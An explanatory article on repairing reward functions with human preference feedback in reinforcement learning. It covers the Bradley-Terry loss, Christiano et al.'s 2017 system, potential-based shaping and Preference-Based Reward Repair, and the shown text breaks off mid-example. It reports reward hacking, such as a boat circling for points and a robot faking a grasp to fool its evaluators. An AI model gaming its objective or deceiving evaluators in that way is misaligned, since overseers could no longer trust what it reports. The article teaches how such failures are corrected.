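# Correcting Reward Functions with Human Feedback on Trajectories in Reinforcement Learning

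## What does it mean to correct a reward function with human feedback?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a game, a simulator or a robot's workspace. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Someone has to supply the reward function, the formula that determines each reward, and this function is the only description of the task that the agent has.

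People who write reward functions often get them wrong, but they tend to be better at noticing when a trained agent does something they never wanted. Correcting a reward function with human feedback makes use of this ability. A person judges runs of the agent, an algorithm changes the reward function to fit those judgements, and the agent trains again on the changed reward.

### A boat that circles instead of racing

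A common example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post about an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

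In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the course has ten checkpoints, the last on the finish line, and the boat earns one point each time it passes one. A run ends at the finish line or after 200 steps, whichever comes first. Sailing the course from start to finish takes 100 steps. Near the start, three checkpoints are so close together that the boat can circle through all three in 20 steps.

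One run of the boat produces a trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, often one or two seconds of video. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 every point counts in full. The boat that races straight to the finish then has a return of 10, and the boat that circles until time runs out has a return of 30. Training on these points leads to the circling boat, and a better training algorithm only gets there sooner.

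The true reward is the function that would express what the designers want, here perhaps a large payment for finishing that shrinks with every step taken. For most tasks, nobody can determine it directly. The checkpoint points are a proxy reward, a function written or obtained in advance that only approximates the true reward. A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network, and is also an approximation. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy reward or a reward model while scoring badly on the true reward, as the circling boat does.

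Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define a proxy reward function as misspecified in an environment if the policy that is best under it earns less true return than the best achievable. Because this definition concerns behaviour, a proxy can be numerically wrong everywhere and do no harm. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Whether a proxy is misspecified also depends on the environment. In a boat race, giving one point per checkpoint might produce decent races if the river is too narrow to turn round in.

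DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a case of reward shaping gone wrong. Shaping means rewarding an agent for progress along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take very long to learn anything. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals the change in some score attached to the state. The boat would then lose by sailing backwards whatever it had gained by sailing forwards, and (with γ = 1) a closed circle would add no reward in total. The checkpoints instead give rewards on every lap and subtract nothing on the way back.

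### Why judging a run is easier than writing the rule

Designers usually correct a reward function by hand. They train an agent, watch it, and change the reward to remove whatever incentive seems to be at fault. Suppose the designer of the boat race sees the boat circling and adds a 50-point bonus for finishing. Racing straight to the finish now earns 60 points, and circling for the whole run still earns 30. But the boat can earn 75 by circling for 100 steps, which collects 15 points, and then sailing the course for another 60. So the retrained boat circles for half the run and then finishes. The designer might then reward each checkpoint only once. This works only if the state records which checkpoints the boat has already passed, because a reward computed from position alone is the same for the first pass and the tenth.

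Judging a trajectory is easier than writing a reward function. The designer has to foresee the total reward that the function would assign to every trajectory training might discover, while a person giving feedback watches one completed trajectory and only has to notice, for example, that the boat is going in circles.

There is some direct evidence of how poorly people foresee the effects of a reward function. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then observed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write a reward function for a toy world of 4×4 or 6×6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set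 only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the food and water.

The reason is the same as in the boat race, where a point for passing a checkpoint seems sensible if one forgets that the boat can come back and collect it again. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% ever mentioned how rewards add up over time.

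The study is limited to one toy task, hour-long sessions, and a sample of mostly doctoral students and advanced undergraduates. Experienced engineers with weeks to spend might do better, but most real tasks have far more than four numbers that could be set wrong.

Booth and colleagues found a further problem with judging a reward function by watching the agent's behaviour. They ranked 5,196 reward functions for the toy world by how well agents trained on them performed, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). A designer who edits until the behaviour looks right may therefore have fitted the reward to one setting of one algorithm. Presumably the same can happen when an algorithm does the editing, because the person still sees only the behaviour from a particular training run.

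Some rewards are hard to write even for a careful designer. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of medical treatment, where a patient's death should count as infinitely bad. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite rewards, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite penalty. When several aims conflict, the designer must also set their relative weights, which nobody may know explicitly. A person comparing two courses of treatment can say which is better without specifying the penalty or the weights.

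People can often demonstrate a task, and some methods learn from demonstrations, but people can also give feedback on tasks they can't demonstrate. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives examples such as flying a simulated helicopter, where only an expert can work the controls but many people can tell good flying from bad. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) is motivated by swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour belongs to the whole swarm. The expert can neither demonstrate it nor say what reward each robot should get, but can still rank what the robots do.

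### The loop

Feedback methods keep the designer's cycle and replace the hand-editing with a fitting procedure:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Run the policy and show a person some of the trajectories, whole or in segments.
3. Collect the person's judgements, for example which of two runs was better.
4. Update the reward function so that it agrees with the judgements.
5. Train again on the updated reward, and return to step 2.

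Wirth and colleagues describe the same cycle in general terms and note that some methods leave out the reward and fit a policy directly to the judgements. An explicit reward has the advantage of defining the task compactly, in a form that can carry over to another agent.

In one turn of the loop for the boat, the person compares the circling run with a plain race to the finish and prefers the race. The circling run scores 30 points and the race scores 10, so the update has to shift the difference by more than 20. Subtracting one point for every repeated pass would do this, because 27 of the circling boat's 30 passes are repeats, which leaves it with 3 points. A finishing bonus of 50 would also work, as would a penalty for every step spent near the start. Since all three corrections fit the person's preference, a single comparison isn't enough to choose between them.

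Further rounds of feedback can correct a wrong guess about the reward. If the algorithm settles on the bonus, the retrained boat will circle for 100 steps and then finish. The person sees that run too and again prefers the straight race, so the bonus alone no longer explains the person's preferences. Much of the loop's value comes from the fact that wrong guesses tend to produce the behaviour that exposes them. This depends on the bad behaviour appearing among the trajectories shown and on the person recognising it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the CoastRunners boat from circling, but its post reports no trial of this.

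### Three uses of the judgements

The loop can start from quite different places, and what a judgement has to accomplish differs with the starting point.

**Learning a reward from nothing.** This method starts with an environment, an untrained policy and no reward function. The first trajectories show a boat drifting, and the human judgements have to convey everything, including that forward is better than backward. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write even a rough reward, but it needs a lot of data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the cost of collecting large sets of preferences as a main reason to look for alternatives.

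A reward model may need correcting when the policy's behaviour has changed since people made the judgements used to train the model. Suppose the early judgements in a boat race all concerned slow, clumsy boats. The model must then extrapolate to score tight circling near the start, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the model overrates. Retraining the model on new judgements of the current policy's trajectories corrects these scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, collected judgements throughout training for this reason.

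**Repairing a proxy reward.** Repair starts with a proxy, a reward function that somebody has already written, and typically with no judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also assume a reference policy, an existing and possibly mediocre policy whose trajectories serve for comparison. Judgements collected later train a correction term, a function that is added to the proxy and starts at zero. This approach assumes the proxy is mostly right, since there would be little benefit in keeping one that is wrong nearly everywhere. The boat race proxy fits this assumption because the first pass of each checkpoint deserves its point and only the reward for repeat passes needs changing.

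In practice these uses overlap. A reward learned from scratch needs updating as soon as the policy improves, and a repaired proxy may need another repair once the agent has trained on it.

### Origins

Training an agent by reacting to what it does is an older idea than the methods that dominate now. In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone had people watch an agent play Tetris and reward its moves. By its third game, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average. In a fuller study in 2009, trainers pressed one key on a keyboard to approve and another to disapprove. Nine people trained Tetris agents, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, a small control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. The Tetris agents reached about 66 lines by the third game. The strongest automatic methods of the time eventually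 cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games.

A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike an agent maximizing an ordinary reward, it does not add up predicted signals over future steps. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who presses the disapproval key has already taken the long-term consequences into account. If a boat were trained this way, the trainer would signal disapproval as soon as the boat turned back towards the checkpoints it had passed.

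Several groups began using comparisons shortly afterwards, at about the same time. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a policy and an expert rank it against earlier ones. They tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. They used the robot's sensor and motor readings to define a set of situations, and described each trajectory by the share of time the robot spent in each one. The ranking then determined a weight for each situation. In the boat example, one ranking of the race above the circling run would lower the weight on being near the start. Their 2012 method, APRIL, added a rule for choosing which policy to demonstrate next, and a couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on Mountain Car and on a cancer-treatment benchmark.

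Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, used preference learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with rankings. Their agent learned to rank the actions available in a state, using comparisons derived from a known reward rather than from an expert. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert compare only two brief runs from the same state, ten steps long on most of their benchmarks, because they considered short clips easier to assess than whole solutions. Their expert was a scripted teacher, a program that stands in for a person, and it compared each clip with a policy written in advance.

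These methods were mostly limited to small problems or hand-chosen features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled them up. They replaced the weighted features with deep neural networks and had non-experts compare one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts.

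## How does a choice between two trajectories become a reward?

A person who prefers one clip to another gives the algorithm no numbers, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Most methods derive rewards from these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into scores. These methods use a reward function to predict which clip people will choose, then adjust the function until its predictions fit the choices people made.

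### The model and its loss

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be two segments, and let r̂(s, a) be the reward that the current reward model gives for taking action a in state s. The hat marks an estimate. Adding up r̂ over the steps of a segment gives its predicted return, R̂(σ). The sum usually has no discounting, which Christiano and colleagues interpret as assuming that people don't care when in the clip something happens. The probability that the person prefers the first segment is then

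P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(R̂(σ₁)) / [exp(R̂(σ₁)) + exp(R̂(σ₂))]

where ≻ stands for "preferred to" and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as exp(score) lets the scores take any value, including negative ones.

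Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R̂(σ₁)) turns the formula into a logistic curve:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R̂(σ₁) − R̂(σ₂)]))

The probability that a person prefers one segment to the other depends only on the difference between their returns. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. If the returns are equal, each segment has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A difference of 1 raises the probability for the segment with the higher return to 0.73, and a difference of 5 raises it to more than 0.99. Under this model, people therefore make mistakes mainly when the two returns are close.

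Suppose that a reward model for the boat race predicts a return of 2 for a clip of circling (σ₁) and 1 for a clip of racing (σ₂). It then gives a probability of 0.73 that the person will prefer the circling. If the person picks the racing clip, the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction missed:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

The sum Σ runs over all labelled pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. The preference label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the boat example, the person chose the second segment, so only the second term remains and the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. If they had chosen the circling clip, the loss would have been −log 0.73, about 0.31.

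Training changes the rewards to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to R̂(σ₁) is P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) − μ₁, which here is 0.73, and the slope with respect to R̂(σ₂) is −0.73. So training lowers the circling clip's return and raises the racing clip's return by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, the returns move from 2 and 1 to about 1.63 and 1.37, and the probability of preferring the circling clip drops to 0.57. A second label preferring the racing clip would reverse their order. If the person had agreed with the prediction, the returns would have moved in the opposite direction, and by less, because the slopes would have had a magnitude of only 0.27.

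*PrefO2O* (2026) still sums the predicted rewards over each segment and fits them with the same probability and loss. This method's main assumption is that people compare returns. An alternative is that they compare segment regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of optimal.

### From a segment to its steps

The loss depends on the rewards of individual steps only through their sum in each clip. So when the person rejects the circling clip in favour of the racing clip, every step in the racing clip gets the same upward push, and every step in the circling clip gets the same downward push, whether the boat was turning back towards a checkpoint or crossing open water.

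Training singles out the step that mattered because most kinds of step appear in both the better and the worse clips. Suppose that each clip has five steps and the reward model stores one number for each kind of step. The racing clip has five steps of open water, and the circling clip has four steps of open water and one repeat pass of a checkpoint. A label favoring the racing clip pushes the reward for open water up five times and down four times, a net of one push up, and pushes the reward for a repeat pass down once. Over many pairs, open water appears about equally often in the better and the worse clip, so its pushes roughly cancel, while the reward for repeat passes keeps falling.

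Correcting the reward takes many labels because real clips differ in several ways at once. If the boat was on fire during the repeat pass, a penalty for fire explains the label as well as a penalty for repeat passes does. Telling which penalty is right requires another comparison in which only the fire or only the repeat pass occurs. A neural network has no separate number for each kind of step, so lowering the reward in one state also lowers it in states that look similar. This makes correction easier by extending it to situations that nobody labelled, but harder because it doesn't belong in some of them.

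*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this ambiguity harms policy learning. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, it used 500 comparisons of segments, labelled by a scripted teacher, to train a model that scores individual actions. It then fitted policies to recorded behaviour in two ways. Weighting each recorded action by its own score gave success rates of 63% with one type of network and 67% with the other. Weighting each action by the total score of its segment gave 78% with both. The single-action scores also became much less useful as the segments grew longer, with most of the decline occurring by a length of about 16 steps.

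The recorded behaviour in this experiment suited scoring whole segments, because it came from four policies of different skill and each segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-action scores to do better where good and bad actions alternate. A boat that sails well and then makes one wrong turn is closer to that case, and scoring the whole segment would penalise the good sailing too.

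Other work tries to assign credit more accurately. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) trains a second network to predict how the environment will develop, and treats the states this network attends to most as the important ones. The method then encourages the reward model to divide a segment's return among its states in proportion to their importance. This improved final performance and learning speed on simulated robot tasks. However, it assumes that the states most useful for prediction are also the ones people care about, and different people may care about different states.

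*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harder learning becomes when feedback covers only whole trajectories. Its algorithm needs a number of runs that grows roughly with the cube of their length, other things being equal. A comparable guarantee holds for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the paper also constructs a two-step task, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, where a learner needs about d² runs if it sees the reward for each step and a number exponential in d if it sees only the total. This worst case shows that credit assignment can be hard even when trajectories are short.

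The designer has to choose a clip length. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their judging time grew in proportion to the length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared complete trajectories and suspected that the resulting difficulty in assigning credit caused some of the noise in their results.

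### What comparisons leave open

Some features of a reward stay unknown however many labels people give. For example, adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the total reward of a k-step segment by c × k. When both segments have k steps, this increase cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, so every predicted probability stays the same.

Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the best policy if all runs have the same length, but it can if they don't. In the boat race, subtracting a point for each repeat pass left the circling run with 3 points and the racing run with 10. The circling run lasts 200 steps and the racing run lasts 100. Adding 0.1 to every step gives the circling run 23 points and the racing run 20, so the boat would go back to circling. People comparing clips of equal length couldn't have detected this change, because it adds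 the same amount to both clips.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a starker example, in which an agent in a small grid loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If the constant turns −1 into +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The paper also found that reward learning failed badly in such grid worlds, with both human and artificial preferences, unless the algorithm accounted for the constant.

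One remedy is to treat the end of a run as a state where the agent stays forever with a reward of 0, and to include steps from that state in the segments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) found that this helped but often left an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the run. Another remedy is to make all runs equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did. In simulated robot tasks where a fall would normally end the run, they let the run continue and added a penalty to the true reward.

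Runs of fixed length also make tests fairer. In CartPole, a standard balancing task, the run ends when the pole falls. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, any constant positive reward solves this task, because the agent collects more reward by keeping the pole up. An algorithm could therefore succeed after learning only the sign of the reward from people, or by happening to start with the right sign.

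The scale of the reward can be unknown too. A person who always picks the segment with the higher return reveals only how the segments rank, and doubling every reward leaves that ranking unchanged. The relative sizes of the rewards can also be unknown, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who compares the outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last.

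People's mistakes help determine the reward because their frequency shows how large the difference in return is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, the second difference in return is twice the first. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind, between segments of every length, would determine the reward of every possible step exactly, whereas error-free comparisons would not. The proof requires that the mistakes follow the logistic curve precisely and that each pair is repeated enough times to measure how often people choose each side, but real data sets meet neither condition.

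The scale of a learned reward also depends on how random the choices are. As Knox and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as changing that randomness. Two people who want the same thing will therefore produce rewards of different sizes if one of them chooses more carefully. If the reward model already predicts the right winner for every labelled pair, multiplying all its rewards by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the rewards would grow without limit if nothing constrained them.

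For these reasons, designers usually normalise learned rewards before the agent trains on them. Christiano and colleagues shifted theirs to an average of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Reinforcement learning algorithms have settings, such as the learning rate, that suit rewards of a certain size, so rescaling let the researchers keep their existing settings. Setting the average to zero is an arbitrary choice of the constant, and it was safe only because their runs could not end early.

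### The 2017 system

Most current methods descend from the system of Christiano and colleagues, which consists of three processes running at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more predicted reward.
2. A selection routine takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.

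The three processes run asynchronously. The first sends trajectories to the second, the second sends labels to the third, and the third sends the updated reward model back to the first. Because the reward changes while the policy trains, the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that can handle a changing reward.

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. For each pair, the person could choose a clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". The system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". The instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore, for example, how many lives the player had left. This suits the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the rewards within the two clips.

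Two additions to the basic method dealt with unreliable reward predictions and unreliable human choices. To handle unreliable predictions, the system used an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. It normalised their outputs and averaged them to get the reward. It also used how much the models disagreed to choose which pairs of trajectories to show people.

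The second addition was an assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5, so 0.73 becomes 0.71. The difference is small here, but the adjustment matters much more when the model is confident and the person disagrees. If the model scores one segment 10 points higher and the person picks the other, the ordinary loss is about 10 and the label changes the rewards nearly as much as any single label can. With the adjustment, the loss can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3, and the label has almost no effect because the choice was more likely a mistake. The drawback is that when the model badly overrates a segment, a person who correctly picks the other one will at first have as little effect as someone who pressed the wrong key.

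The first tests used eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. Each task had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the results. They trained agents on 700 human labels and, for comparison, on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher that always picked the segment with the higher true reward.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called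 Ant. There, people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which worked better than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the agents trained on human labels used 5,500 labels each. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels matched or came close to agents trained on the real score. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on scripted labels eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never reached it. Human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels.

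Qbert and the racing game Enduro were exceptions. The Qbert agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the score.

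The researchers also taught three behaviours for which they had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took the researchers two hours, and the resulting flip was less elegant. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent playing Enduro learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it.

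People took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so 700 labels took less than an hour. Each experiment with contractors required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. In an Atari run of 50 million steps, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover about 0.5% of the agent's steps.

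These results strongly demonstrate that the method can work, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it works. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while those with scripted labels are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers provided the labels for two of the robot tasks. The research team provided the labels for all three new behaviours, and only they judged the resulting behaviours, by eye.

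The team also tested whether comparisons lose information that scores would keep by fitting the reward model directly to each segment's true total reward, a more exact score than any person could give. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely. On the Atari games, where the system kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither approach was consistently better.

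### Correcting a reward model that the agent has begun to exploit

If the early labels covered only slow, clumsy boats, the predicted return of 2 for circling is a guess, and the policy may learn to exploit it. Once the person sees clips of circling, each rejection produces a high loss and lowers the reward for circling. When that reward falls below the reward for racing, further training moves the policy away from circling. Labels collected only at the start can't make this correction, and Christiano and colleagues saw some bizarre behaviour when they relied on such labels.

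The correction requires two clips that show different behaviour. If both show the boat circling, the person will call a tie, and a tie between two segments with equal predicted returns does not change the reward model. An agent that only circles therefore produces few useful pairs. One way to get more is to draw pairs from a store of both older and newer behaviour. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026) does this for a traffic-control agent, with a language model labelling the pairs.

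Correcting the reward model changes the policy only if the agent then trains on the new rewards. In the 2017 system this happened automatically, since the agent always trained on new trajectories scored by the latest reward model. Many other algorithms reuse stored steps, each saved with the reward it received at the time. If the boat's old laps keep their old rewards, the agent keeps learning to circle after the reward model has changed. The traffic system avoids this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

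New labels also need enough weight. If the reward model is trained on 5,000 old labels and 50 new ones, the new ones contribute about 1% of the loss. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues trained only on the latest 3,000 labels in their Atari experiments. This discards the earliest labels, which may be the only ones in which sailing is preferred to drifting. They also collected fewer labels as training went on, so that the reward was usable early and could still adapt later. *PrefPI* (2026), which compares ways of steering a policy towards new behaviour, works in rounds instead. For the methods that use a reward model, it collects new preference labels and updates the model in every round.

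This method assumes that the person can recognise the exploit. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The evaluators approved, and more labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

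## How can preferences repair a reward function that already exists?

The system of Christiano and colleagues builds the whole reward from people's choices. A repair keeps the reward that a designer has already written and learns only what to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction term

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and g is the correction term, usually a neural network. This form can represent any true reward, because g can be the difference between the true reward and the proxy. It is useful because g may be much simpler than the full reward. In the boat race, for example, g only has to be negative on repeat passes and zero everywhere else.

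The fitting procedure hardly changes. The predicted return of a trajectory is now the proxy's total reward plus the total of the correction g, and training adjusts g while the proxy stays fixed. But a large class of additions to the reward can't change the optimal policy, so a repair needs a correction outside that class.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Suppose a designer attaches a score Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and rewards the agent for each step by the change in that score:

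F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the potential-based shaping that DeepMind discussed in connection with the boat. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to any reward function leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was. The proof comes from adding up F along a trajectory, with each later step discounted:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

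The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂). Every intermediate state cancels in this way, which is why mathematicians call it a telescoping sum. After T steps only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an infinite run with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer can set Φ to zero at the end. Either way, the addition changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the gaps between policies don't change.

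Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the theorem with a bicycle on a path of four places. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth earns a point each time, and a rider with unlimited time scores higher by never arriving. If the designer instead gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back loses 4. Riding back and forth then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything. The example is based on a real failure that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. Their simulated bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal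 and had not punished it for driving away.

A potential can still affect how quickly the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for algorithms that keep a running estimate of the return following each action, adding F has the same effect on learning as starting those estimates at Φ. So a potential works like a first guess, which later experience overrides. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the idea on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, although the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

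The theorem implies that adding a potential-based term can't repair a reward function that favors the wrong behavior. Rewarding the boat for its progress along the river in this form might speed up training, but the boat would still learn to circle. Revising the potential after every round of feedback wouldn't help either. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an extension of the theorem to potentials that change during training. The extension holds as long as each step uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it.

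Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, any addition that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some environment, though perhaps not the one at hand. A correction term therefore cannot be potential-based, and it must change the reward in the right place. In the boat race, it must lower the total reward for going around a closed loop, which no potential-based term can do when γ = 1.

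The theorem also affects what a correction term can learn from labels. When a person compares two complete runs from the same start, a potential adds the same amount to both returns and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Labels on complete runs therefore provide no information about this part of the reward, but it can't affect the best policy anyway. Short clips begin and end in different states, so a potential can raise the predicted return of one clip above that of another. Some of what a correction term learns from clips may therefore improve its predictions without changing the best policy.

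### Preference-Based Reward Repair

In October 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), a method designed for proxies that lead to very bad behaviour. It needs a proxy reward and a reference policy, which might come from hand-written rules or from imitating a few demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction, which is zero in the first round.
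2. Run this policy and the reference policy the same number of times each.
3. Pair every run of the trained policy with every run of the reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Add the labels to those from earlier rounds and fit a new correction term to all of them.
5. Return to step 1 with the new correction.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good, but it has to supply runs that lack the exploit. A preference between two circling boats gives little information about circling. When people compare a circling boat with a clumsy one that reaches the finish, circling is the obvious difference.

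The loss in step 4 has three parts:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × L⁺ + λ₂ × L⁻

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy, with preferences predicted from the corrected reward. The other two parts, L⁺ and L⁻, divide the labelled pairs by whether the original proxy gives the preferred run the higher return. L⁺ covers the pairs that the proxy ranks correctly. It squares the total correction on each run, adds the two squares, and averages the sums over pairs, which discourages changes where the proxy already seems to work. L⁻ covers the pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly and squares the total correction on the preferred run only. Training can therefore lower the rejected run's return without a penalty from L⁻, but is penalized for raising the preferred run's return.

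A small race shows why this matters. The course has six checkpoints, the last on the finish line, and γ = 1. One boat passes all six and finishes, for a proxy return of 6. The other passes the first five, circles back and passes the same five again before time runs out, for a return of 10. The person prefers the boat that finished. The proxy gives this choice a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−[6 − 10])) = 0.02

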